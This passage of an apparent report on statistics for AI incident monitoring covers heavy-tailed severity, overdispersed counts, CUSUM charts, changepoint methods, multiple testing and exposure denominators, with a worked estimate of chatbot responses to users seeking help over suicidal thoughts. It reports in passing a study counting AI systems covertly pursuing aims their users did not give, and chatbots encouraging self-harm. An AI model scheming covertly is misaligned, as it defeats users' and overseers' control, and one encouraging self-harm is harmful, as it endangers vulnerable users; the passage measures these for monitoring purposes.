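Other researchers have found changes in the same wars. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled the sizes of all the wars in the list, including the smaller ones, and let the distribution change at an unknown date. The most likely date was 1950, after which wars were less deadly. An earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, had put the change at 1965. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019), which also included civil wars, found changes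 around 1910 and 1950, and in the 1830s and 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) describes a method that gives extra weight to dates an analyst already considers plausible. Applied to these data, it kept two main breaks and discarded several others.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Clauset tested whether very large wars had become rarer, while Nygård and colleagues used wars of every size and so had more evidence. Clauset accepts that the process behind wars may have changed after 1945, and rules out only a dramatic change. Clauset's test can't settle whether a moderate change has taken place, because it needs another century of data.

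### Data breaches

Data breaches are a closer parallel to AI incidents, since they also involve software, growing exposure and patchy public disclosure. In 2014 the security company Symantec reported that the number of records exposed in breaches had risen 493% in a year. Part of that rise came from a single breach at Court Ventures, which was first reported as 200 million records and later as 3.1 million. With the correction, the rise was still 282%.

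Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, asked whether a jump like that meant anything. They used 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to 2015 for which the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit, had listed the number of records exposed. Of more than 20 distributions they tried, only the log-normal fitted the sizes. (In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Its tail is heavy, though it eventually thins out faster than a power law.)

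Edwards and colleagues then compared models in which the average logarithm of breach size changed over time, along a straight line or a more complicated curve, with one in which it stayed constant. They used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises each extra parameter. The constant model scored best for both malicious breaches and accidents such as lost laptops. The daily number of breaches showed no trend either. When the researchers simulated histories from this unchanging model, the number of exposed records rose by 282% in 17.6% of year-to-year transitions.

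Edwards and colleagues' model let the typical size of a breach change but held the spread of sizes fixed, so it could have missed a tail that grew heavier while the typical breach stayed the same. They partly addressed this by separately fitting the 214 breaches of at least 500,000 records, and again found no trend. The last year of data included breaches at the health insurer Anthem Inc. (80 million records) and the dating site Ashley Madison (37 million). Two breaches that large occurred in the same year in only about 1% of simulations, and Edwards and colleagues could not tell whether this was bad luck or the start of something new.

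### Dragon kings

All of these studies treat the largest disasters as bigger versions of the smaller ones. The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some disasters, which he calls dragon kings, are a different kind of event. A separate mechanism, such as a cascade of failures that operators can no longer stop, amplifies them far beyond the size expected from the ordinary distribution. Extending a curve fitted to smaller events therefore underestimates how often they occur.

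Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues looked for dragon kings among nuclear accidents. They measured severity by the amount of radiation released, on a scale where each step means ten times as much. Fifteen accidents scored above 3.5. Most of them fitted a power law and scored 5 or less, but four (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) scored between 7 and 8, and none scored between 5 and 7.

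The researchers compared a single power law for all 15 accidents with a power law plus a separate cluster at the top. The model with the cluster fitted significantly better (p = 0.04), meaning there would be a 4% chance of a difference at least this large if the single power law were true. In the model with the cluster, each of the four accidents had at least a 94% probability of belonging to it.

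The evidence from costs was weaker. Tests on the three most expensive accidents since 1980 gave p-values of around 0.1, and on a graph those accidents lay roughly in line with the rest. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concluded from the radiation and cost data together that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings.

The p-value of 0.04 is modest evidence, because there were only fifteen accidents and the gap between 5 and 7 was visible before anyone tested it. But the idea matters for AI, where a flaw shared by every copy of a popular model could turn one failure into thousands on the same day. An analyst who had seen only isolated failures would have no data on how large such an event could be.

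A dragon king is not necessarily a sign of a new risk regime. Kyshtym happened in 1957 and Fukushima in 2011, so if a separate mechanism turns some nuclear accidents into runaway disasters, it has probably existed for most of the industry's history. A dragon king among AI incidents could likewise come from a mechanism that had always existed but never been triggered.

### Testing whether the tail has shifted

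The most direct test for a new regime is to compare the sizes of events before and after some date. Wheatley and colleagues did this for nuclear accidents costing over $20 million, with 44 before 1980 and 59 after. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of accidents below each cost in the two periods and takes the largest difference. The p-value was 0.015. A similar comparison of the 1980s with the years from 1990 to 2014 gave 0.98, so they found no sign of a second shift after Chernobyl.

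The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive to the middle of a distribution, and the median cost of an accident had fallen by almost three-quarters, so a low p-value could reflect that fall alone. The evidence about the tail comes from the fitted curves. Before 1980 the probability of larger losses fell off exponentially, and afterwards it followed a power law. Wheatley and colleagues also chose 1980 partly because the data appeared to change there, which makes the p-value look like stronger evidence than it is.

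Comparing fitted exponents tests the tail more directly. For a power law, the standard estimate is

**a ≈ number of events ÷ sum of ln(size ÷ threshold)**

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all events above the threshold. The analyst estimates *a* for each period and checks whether the difference is large compared with the standard errors.

A small drop in *a* can make extreme events much more common and still be very hard to detect. If *a* falls from 1 to 0.8, events at least 1,000 times the threshold become four times as common, going from one in 1,000 to about one in 250. With 30 events above the threshold in each period, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the change only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times out of five would take more than 300 events in each period.

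Failing to find a difference therefore doesn't show that the tails are the same. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no significant difference between the exponents for wars before and after the Second World War, then treated the distributions as identical. A book review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) criticizes him for this inference.

A change is harder to detect when its date is unknown. Fagan and colleagues simulated 600 power-law events and raised *a* from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through, which made events at least 100 times the size of the threshold ten times rarer. They repeated this 1,000 times and tested many combinations of standard changepoint methods. Most combinations failed to find exactly one change, let alone its date, and some reported more than ten false changes. The best results came from a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

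An analyst can also let *a* drift gradually, much as Edwards and colleagues did with the average logarithm of breach size, and keep the drift only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameter. This suits a slow trend better than a split at one date, but it still needs many large events. Lowering the threshold adds events, but the analyst may then mistake a change in small harms for a change in disasters.

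### The missing severity data for AI

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that fits a severity distribution to AI incidents, though two come close. *RiskNet* (2026) groups news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and finds that the number of reports per incident has a tail close to a power law. But the number of reports measures how much attention an incident gets, and a minor embarrassment at a famous company can get more coverage than a serious injury elsewhere. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the errors that 21 language models made in tests. For 17 of the models, severe errors were more common than an exponential curve would predict, but a pure power law was not the best fit for any of them. Because the test errors had no victims and the grading scale has a maximum, the results can't show how bad a real incident might get.

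The main obstacle is that incident databases rarely record severity as an amount. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker's data on 1,498 incidents, each with separate severity ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The ratings are ordinal, so a higher rating means a worse harm, but not by any fixed factor. Nobody can use them to calculate how many times worse an incident was than the previous record, or to estimate *a*.

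Scales with a top grade also understate the most extreme events, which matter most here. The official scale for nuclear accidents stops at 7, but Wheatley and colleagues calculated that Fukushima would need a score between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

An ordinal scale is enough for the simplest calculation, because *m* ÷ (*n* + *m*) requires only a ranking, provided that few incidents tie for the top grade. Any further calculation requires amounts, such as money lost, people injured or accounts exposed, and enough serious incidents. When Abraham and colleagues weighted self-driving car incidents by severity, they found a slight upward trend (p = 0.078), a hint that incidents were becoming more serious even though their number had levelled off. But 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, and only three reached the grade "Substantial".

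## Testing whether incidents have become more frequent

Incidents are much easier to count than to grade by severity. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The first check is whether this 55% rise could be due to chance.

### Comparing two years

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, in which events occur independently and at a constant rate. If the expected count is μ, then

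**P(exactly n events) = e^(−μ) × μⁿ ÷ n!**

In this model the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the expected count. If the expected count for a year is 300, the standard deviation is about 17, so any total from 266 to 334 would be unremarkable.

Suppose that the expected count was the same in 2024 and 2025. Each of the 595 incidents is then equally likely to belong to either year, as if someone had tossed a coin 595 times. On average 297.5 would fall in 2025, with a standard deviation of 12.2. The actual figure of 362 is 5.3 standard deviations higher. A shortcut gives the same answer:

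**z = (later count − earlier count) ÷ √(later count + earlier count) = 129 ÷ √595 ≈ 5.3**

If nothing had changed, a gap at least this wide would have a chance of about one in eight million.

*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft uses this kind of test to find out whether new software makes its cloud machines fail more often. The test still works if the machines with the new software have run for longer than those without it, but the odds of the coin change. If one group ran for twice as long and the software makes no difference, each failure has a two-in-three chance of belonging to that group.

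Even if the test is valid, a z of 5.3 shows only that the recorded count changed. By the same adjustment, 50% growth in exposure multiplied by reporting probability between the two years would put 60% of the incidents, or 357, in 2025 without any change in the harm rate. The actual 2025 total was 362.

### When incidents cluster

The test above isn't valid for the AI Incident Database, because its entries don't arrive independently. For example, a single editor, Atherton, decided to work backwards through the Kosovo press, which produced at least 13 entries.

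If entries always came in batches of ten, the totals for 2024 and 2025 would represent about 23 and 36 independent batches, and z would fall from 5.3 to 1.7. A gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed, so the rise would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level.

Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning more variation in counts than independent events at a constant rate would produce. Dividing z by the square root of the variance-to-mean ratio corrects for it. For batches of ten, the ratio is ten, which reduces z from 5.3 to about 1.7 (5.3 ÷ √10). The rise from 233 to 362 is no longer significant if the ratio exceeds about 7.3.

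A variance-to-mean ratio of ten is not extreme for annual totals. Totals near 300 would have that ratio if the expected count varied by about 17% from year to year for temporary reasons.

Ignoring overdispersion produces many false alarms. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the false alarm rate in epidemic data. By this formula, a Poisson test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 49% of the time when the variance is eight times the mean, and 60% when it is fourteen times the mean. Simulations in *A cautionary note regarding count models of alcohol consumption*, a paper on clinical trials, gave corresponding rates of 47% and 58%.

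The standard remedy is the negative binomial model, which treats the expected count in each period as random too. In its most common form,

**variance = μ + μ² ÷ k**

where a smaller *k* means more scatter. When *k* is very large the second term vanishes and the model becomes Poisson. In this form, recording more incidents in each period barely improves the precision, because whatever pushed the rate up that month pushed it up for all of them. More periods are what help. Two annual totals can't even reveal how large *k* is, so the ratio of ten above is an assumption, and an analyst would need monthly counts or a longer history to check it.

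The variance-to-mean ratio also depends on what the analyst counts. Abraham and colleagues describe variances 12 to 14 times the mean in their data on self-driving cars and deepfakes. But when they counted self-driving-car incidents by the month in which they happened, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean, and the Poisson model fitted almost as well as the negative binomial. The larger figures apparently come from counting by report date, which matters because news reports about one crash tend to appear together.

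*Scheming in the wild* (2026) shows how much the choice of statistical model can affect the p-value. It searched openly available sources for incidents in which AI systems appeared to scheme, or covertly pursue aims their users had not given them. The average rose from 2.0 incidents a day in the month beginning 12 October 2025 to 10.0 a day in the month ending 12 March 2026. A Poisson regression over all 152 days gave a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴², while a negative binomial regression on the same data gave 0.006.

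Both p-values are statistically significant, but the drop in significance between them is puzzling. The study reports an overdispersion ratio of 1.80, which alone would raise the p-value only to about 10⁻²⁴. Raising it to 0.006 would require a variance about 25 times the Poisson figure, so the refit probably assumed far more scatter than the data had. The evidence that the count rose looks strong either way, but neither p-value is a good measure of its strength.

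Pandey and colleagues partly defend the Poisson test. They applied it to negative binomial data and found that it traded false alarms against missed changes about as well as a test built for such data. But a threshold labelled "5%" may give false alarms half the time. Someone who knows this can set a stricter threshold, but finding the right one requires a long record of periods in which nothing changed, and nobody has such a record for AI incidents.

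### How much data a test needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Suppose severe AI incidents used to happen once a year on average and now happen twice a year. Over nine years, the old rate would produce nine incidents on average, with a 4% chance of 15 or more. The new rate would produce 18 on average, with a 79% chance of 15 or more. So it takes about nine years of data to distinguish the new rate from the old one.

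Even nine years is optimistic, because it assumes that the old rate is known exactly. If an analyst has to estimate the old rate from incident records, the comparison requires about 18 years of records before the change and 18 years after it. Overdispersion lengthens the wait roughly in proportion to the ratio of variance to mean.

The ability to detect a change in frequency depends on the number of incidents recorded, not the number of years covered. A rise from 10 incidents a month to 20 can be detected in about a month. Smaller changes require far more incidents, and detecting a 20% rise takes a period in which the old rate would have produced about 165. Tests of frequency therefore work best for minor harms, which are common, and worst for disasters.

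An analyst who finds no significant rise in severe incidents over two or three years has therefore learned very little.

### CUSUM charts

The two-year comparison looks back at data that someone has already collected. A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") watches for a change as each new count arrives. Factories have long used it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The rule is

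**Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)**

where *xₜ* is the latest count, *k* is an allowance, and *S* starts at zero. Each month the analyst adds the new count to the running score and subtracts the allowance. If the result is negative, the score goes back to zero. When it reaches a threshold *h*, the chart gives an alarm.

The allowance lies between the old rate and the rate that the analyst wants to catch. For Poisson counts the best choice is (new rate − old rate) ÷ ln(new rate ÷ old rate). To catch a rise from two incidents a month to four, that is 2.9, or 3 after rounding. With *h* set at 5, a run of six months might look like this:

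| Month | Incidents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 0 |
| February | 1 | 0 |
| March | 5 | 2 |
| April | 3 | 2 |
| May | 4 | 3 |
| June | 5 | 5 (alarm) |

At the old rate, any given month has a 5% chance of five or more incidents, so neither March nor June would be alarming alone. The chart responds to high counts accumulating across months.

Any threshold trades off false alarms against *detection delay*, the time between a real change and the alarm. The table gives averages for the same chart with two thresholds. The delay is for a rate that doubles when the score is zero.

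| Threshold | Time between false alarms, Poisson counts | Time between false alarms, variance twice the mean | Detection delay, Poisson counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 months | 14 months | 3.3 months |
| 5 | 189 months | 32 months | 5.2 months |

If incident counts follow a Poisson distribution, a threshold of 5 gives one false alarm about every 16 years. Fairly mild overdispersion shortens that interval to less than three years.

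CUSUM charts also require a known old rate and steady exposure. If the number of AI users grows every month, a chart of raw counts will eventually give an alarm however safe the systems are. The limits on power still apply when data are sparse. If severe incidents happen once a year, almost every month has a count of zero or one, and the chart will either take years to give an alarm or give one after a couple of unlucky events.

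### What a false alarm costs

The 5% standard is a convention that doesn't account for what happens after an alarm, which may range from a phone call to a product withdrawal. Abraham and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by weighing the social consequences of false alarms against those of missed changes, and expect these thresholds to differ between regulators and civil-society groups.

The calculation is simple if the analyst can put a probability on the change. Acting is worthwhile when

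**probability of a real change > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed change)**

If missing a change would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability of a change reaches 10%. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one disaster raised the probability of a new regime from 5% to 31%. That is high enough to justify a look-back search, which takes little effort, but not a measure that would do more harm after a false alarm than missing a real change would.

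The same reasoning applies to the CUSUM threshold. Lowering it from 5 to 3 adds about one false alarm every four years and lets the test detect a real doubling of the incident rate about two months sooner. If real doublings happen once in ten years, the lower threshold is better when a month of undetected doubling is worse than about 1.3 false alarms. That is almost certainly the case for harms such as suicides linked to chatbots, though probably not for embarrassing but harmless chatbot errors.

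People stop responding to alarms that are usually false, and this drawback of low thresholds is hard to put into the formula.

### Searching for breaks in past data

Changepoint methods search a whole series for the dates at which its level changed. The basic difficulty is that adding another break always improves the fit, up to the absurd point where every month is its own regime. The analyst therefore charges a penalty for each break and minimises

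**total misfit within segments + penalty × number of breaks**

The monthly counts 1, 2, 1, 2, 4, 5, 4, 5 show how the penalty affects the number of breaks. Misfit here is the sum of the squared distances of each count from its segment's average, and a break is added only if it reduces the misfit by more than the penalty. With no break, the average is 3 and the misfit is 20. A break in the middle gives averages of 1.5 and 4.5 and reduces the misfit by 18, to 2. A penalty of 5 therefore allows that break and no other, while a penalty of 20 allows none. A penalty of 0.3 is low enough to justify even splitting off the first month.

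PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) quickly finds the best segmentation without trying every combination of dates. It moves through the series one month at a time, building the best segmentation so far from those of earlier months. At each step, it discards any date that can no longer be the start of the latest segment in the best solution.

The number of segments depends on the penalty, and the speed doesn't help with choosing it. Abraham and colleagues got between two and eight segments from the same deepfake data by varying the penalty. For self-driving cars, they chose a penalty partly because the resulting breaks lined up with known events, so that match is not independent evidence that the breaks are real.

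The usual version of PELT assumes that counts are independent, that their mean is constant within each segment, and that their scatter is about the same in every segment. Incident counts break all three assumptions. In sparse data, PELT can classify a single month with four incidents among many zeros as a short regime, and it splits a steady upward trend into a series of steps.

A hidden Markov model assumes that each month is in one of a few unobserved states, such as "calm" or "elevated". Each state has its own distribution of incident counts, and each possible move between states has a fixed probability. Software estimates these distributions and probabilities from the data, then calculates how likely each state is in each month.

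For example, suppose that calm months average one incident, elevated months average four, and there is a 5% chance of switching each month. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that last month was elevated. Allowing for a switch, the chance that this month is elevated is 9.5% before its incidents are counted. A count of four is about 13 times more likely in an elevated month than in a calm one, so it raises the chance to 57%. If next month also has four incidents, the chance that next month is elevated is 94%. If next month has none, the chance is 6%.

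This is more informative than a list of dates because it shows how uncertain each classification is. But the model needs enough data to learn what each state looks like. Abraham and colleagues fitted a six-state version to self-driving-car incidents, using bell curves to represent the monthly counts. More than half of the months had no incidents, and none had more than four. The bell curves narrowed to spikes at the whole numbers, so the states did little more than relabel the counts from 0 to 4. The researchers acknowledge that a version designed for counts would have been more suitable.

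Hidden Markov models have another weakness in detecting new regimes. They work best when states recur, because each return to a state provides more data for estimating that state. A regime that has just begun has no earlier examples, so the model may assign its first months to the most similar earlier state.

### A bend placed at 2021

An analyst can also choose the date of a break by eye. One forecasting model fits a Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database's annual totals and lets the growth rate change at 2021, because its developers noticed that recorded incidents began to climb steeply around then. The model predicts six to eleven times as many incidents a year by 2030.

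That may be a sensible way to make a forecast, but it isn't evidence that anything changed in 2021. If someone picks the date where the data appear to bend, a model with a bend there will fit better than one without. Wheatley and colleagues had the same problem with 1980 in their nuclear data.

The builders checked the model by predicting the totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024 from earlier years only. The model's average error was smaller than that of a simple extrapolation. But the model included the bend in every prediction, and a forecaster at the end of 2021 could not have known to include it, so the check used some information from the future.

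There are two fair ways to test for a break. One is to fix the date using outside knowledge, such as the release of a particular model, before looking at the counts. The other is to search for the date that best fits a break and adjust for the search. In a long series, searching the middle 70% of possible dates raises the threshold for significance at the 5% level from about two standard errors to about three. The database has only about a dozen annual totals, too few for that adjustment to be reliable, and the test would still need a correction for overdispersion.

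A significant bend also would not show what caused it. Stanford HAI dates the launch of the AI Incident Database to 2020, so a bend at 2021 could simply result from people starting to collect incidents in earnest.

### Testing many kinds of harm

Analysts rarely test only the total. They also look at fraud, deepfakes, self-driving cars, medical errors and so on, and each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent categories and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

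**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%**

Running many CUSUM charts also makes false alarms more frequent. If each chart gives a false alarm every 16 years, 20 of them together will give one about every nine months.

The MIT AI Risk Repository reports trends across many categories of incident. For example, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025. The growth in fraud may well be real, but four rises in a row are weak evidence for it when someone has picked them out of a long list of categories. If a category's share drifted at random, it would rise four times in a row with a probability of one in 16. Among 20 such categories, one or two would probably rise every year, and another one or two would fall every year.

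The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests. With 20 categories, each test uses a threshold of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The stricter threshold lowers each test's power, so telling two severe incidents a year from one takes about twice the original nine years.

A less strict method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. In the standard version, the analyst ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. The analyst finds the last p-value that is below its limit and raises an alarm for that result and all those ranked before it. This suits a regulator who can investigate several leads and can accept that about one in twenty will be false.

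Abraham and colleagues tested whether 17 events, including fatal crashes and new regulations, had changed the number of self-driving-car incidents. They compared the six months before each event with the six months after, and applied a false-discovery correction. None of the 17 comparisons showed a significant change. Since there were only about 0.6 incidents a month, each comparison typically set three or four incidents against three or four others, and would usually have missed even a doubling. The events also overlapped. The fatal Uber crash of March 2018 and Uber's suspension of testing later that month were effectively the same test, so they produced identical results.

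### Tests that allow constant checking

Ordinary tests assume that the analyst decides in advance when to look at the data. Someone monitoring AI incidents looks again whenever new ones arrive, and each look can produce a false alarm. Running a 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

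Some newer tests remain valid however often anyone checks the data. They work like a series of bets. The analyst starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the analyst can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. Rejecting the hypothesis when the money reaches $20 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

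For severe incidents that used to happen once a year and may now happen twice a year, the fund is worth

**2^(number of incidents) × e^(−number of years)**

Each incident doubles the fund, and each quiet year cuts it by 63%. After two years with seven incidents it would hold $17, and an eighth would take it to $35. The fund's value is the same ratio of probabilities that Bayes' rule uses, but it needs no prior. If the rate has doubled, the fund takes eight or nine years on average to reach $20, so constant checking doesn't fix the shortage of data, though it does catch an extreme rise early. The formula still assumes that incidents are independent, so a cluster of related ones could make the fund grow even if the underlying rate hasn't risen.

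In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) applied tests of this kind to reports of harm, to find out whether particular groups of people appear in the reports more often than their share of the population would suggest. For example, if young men make up 10% of the people who received a vaccine, the test might check whether they account for more than 20% of the reports of a side effect. The result is updated as each report arrives, and each group is tested separately, with a Bonferroni correction.

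The researchers first tried the betting test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm, so the test flagged a group only once its fund had grown 290-fold. When they replayed the reports in order of arrival, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. But Dai and colleagues already knew this when they chose to study myocarditis. In early 2021, someone would first have had to suspect it, and the researchers suggest that published case studies could have prompted that suspicion.

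Their second trial used 2019 data on 183,000 American mortgage applicants rejected by three large lenders. The researchers simulated which applicants would complain and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. If everyone complained, the betting test needed about 520 complaints on average to find a group with more than 1.2 times its expected share of complaints, and about 10,000 with a threshold of 1.8 times.

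The mortgage data also show that a statistically valid test doesn't correct for differences in who complains. In one simulation, the applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, though they had the least cause to. A quicker test, whose error rate is only approximate, then picked out groups that really were over-represented among the complaints. On average, though, their members were just 5% more likely than other applicants to have been treated unfairly, meaning refused despite healthy finances.

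Dai and colleagues' method compares groups, so it would not detect a harm that doubled for everyone at once. They exclude catalogues of notable accidents, such as the AI Incident Database, because the method requires individual reports about one system and a known population of users. An AI company has both, so it could test, for instance, whether a new model's share of complaints is more than twice its share of conversations. Growth in the total number of users would not distort that comparison, because the old and new models would be running at the same time.

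## Exposure and base rates

Comparing two models that run side by side avoids the problem of growing use. To compare one year with another, an analyst has to divide each year's harm by a measure of exposure, and the result can depend on which measure they choose.

### Choosing a denominator

Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled over a similar period. One likely reason is that people moved to the app, which web-traffic figures miss. Messages grew even faster. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that weekly messages rose more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, partly because existing users became more active.

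Suppose that the number of harmful events doubled over such a year.

| Denominator | Growth over the year | Change in the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the country | Almost none | Up about 100% |
| Website visits | 1.5 times | Up 33% |
| Weekly users | 3 times | Down 33% |
| Messages | 5 times | Down 60% |

A health service that has to treat the victims needs the rate per resident. A rate meant to show whether the product has become more dangerous should use a denominator that counts opportunities for the harm in question. A single reply with a wrong drug dose can hurt someone, so messages or conversations are a sensible denominator for that harm. Dependence on a chatbot builds up over months, so the number of users is a better one. If the same people send twice as many messages and the same number become dependent, harm per message halves even though users are no safer.

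AI agents raise the same problem. If an agent's typical task grows from 20 actions to 100 while harm per action halves, harm per task rises to 2.5 times its previous level. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 test runs give a rate of about one in 47,000. But runs on machines with no route to the internet could not have produced a break-in, so they don't belong in the denominator, and removing them would raise the rate.

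Growth can also change who is exposed. Suppose 100 million early users suffer 400 harmful events a year, and 100 million less vulnerable newcomers suffer 200. Adding the newcomers lowers the annual rate from four events per million users to three, although nobody's risk has changed. This is a realistic concern for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages and that use spread beyond the most established markets.

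The denominator must keep the same definition over time and cover the same systems as the harms. Miles driven by self-driving cars come close to this, but deepfakes have no comparable measure. Abraham and colleagues instead added up the stars that eight deepfake programs received on GitHub, a code-sharing site, halving each star's weight every 24 months. Developers give stars to projects they like, so the total doesn't measure how many deepfakes people made. After adjusting for stars and media attention, the researchers dated the jump in deepfake incidents to March 2022, whereas the raw count surged only in 2023.

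### A framework for estimating trends

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate harm from exposure using public data. The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count, and a timeframe. If a search of incident records finds many near matches but few full ones, the question is probably too narrow.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available. The framework has four tiers of evidence:

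1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a crash register.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A range supplied by experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Confidence in the result can be no higher than confidence in the weakest estimate. If both trends are clear enough, they place the harm in one of four trajectories:

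| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

Mengesha and colleagues called wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition in the United States "unclassifiable" because the data on exposure were too poor. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in each year from 2022 to 2024, but nobody keeps an inventory of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. The best measure of exposure was the share of jurisdictions using the technology. A survey had put it at 20% in 2020, and extrapolating to 2025 gave anything from 25% to 56%. They also left AI-enabled cyberattacks unclassified because nobody can count the attempts.

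Abstaining keeps a gap in the records from being mistaken for evidence of safety. But the four labels don't measure scale, so the number of victims of a harm labeled "mitigating" may still be growing.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The framework's main example concerns how often chatbots encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it each year in conversations where US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

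Incident databases give only a minimum count of incidents. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so they built a second-tier estimate from ChatGPT's user numbers.

ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% of them were American. To include other chatbots, the researchers divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from roughly 75% to 60% over that period. They estimated that 34 million Americans used chatbots each week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

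OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 34 million users have 51,000 such conversations a week, and 243 million have about 365,000. Over the full years, the totals are about 4 million and 12 million.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's test results that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

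| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

Exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating". Per US resident, undesired responses still rose about 1.7-fold.

To allow for uncertainty, the researchers ran a simulation that varied each estimate. They gave both harm figures an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate, and both exposure figures a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave weights of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

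With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of simulations, rises in about 14%, and barely changes in the rest. The framework treats only the difference between the falls and the rises, about 68%, as classifiable, and divides it between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to the falls and rises. The resulting 58.6% for "mitigating" is a deliberately cautious score and is easy to mistake for the simulated probability that harm per conversation fell, which is about 82%.

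The simulation also varies harm and exposure independently, though both depend on the same estimate of the number of users. If that estimate is too high, both figures are too high and their ratio stays the same. If the simulation let this shared error cancel while keeping the total uncertainty about harm unchanged, the weight on "mitigating" would rise to about 80%.

### Testing the assumptions

In this estimate, harm is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the undesired share, so dividing harm by exposure gives back the undesired share. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on the fall in that share from 60% to 33%, and the 0.15% figure hardly affects it.

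The totals depend heavily on the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025 as an initial estimate, with no equivalent for 2024. If the true figure for 2024 was 0.25%, undesired responses did not rise, and there were about 4 million in each year. ChatGPT's users have changed enough to make this a real possibility. PPC Land reports that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from about 20% in the early months to slightly over half by June 2025. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives no newer prevalence figure, so extending the estimate to 2026 would mean reusing the 0.15%.

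Applying one company's figures to every chatbot is also risky. Google had published no comparable number for Gemini by May 2026, and companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, tend to agree with their users. If a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 were with other companies' chatbots, and these did not improve, the overall undesired share would be about 42%, and harm per conversation would have fallen to 0.7 of its 2024 level instead of 0.55.

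The response totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A response can also fall short of OpenAI's standard without encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

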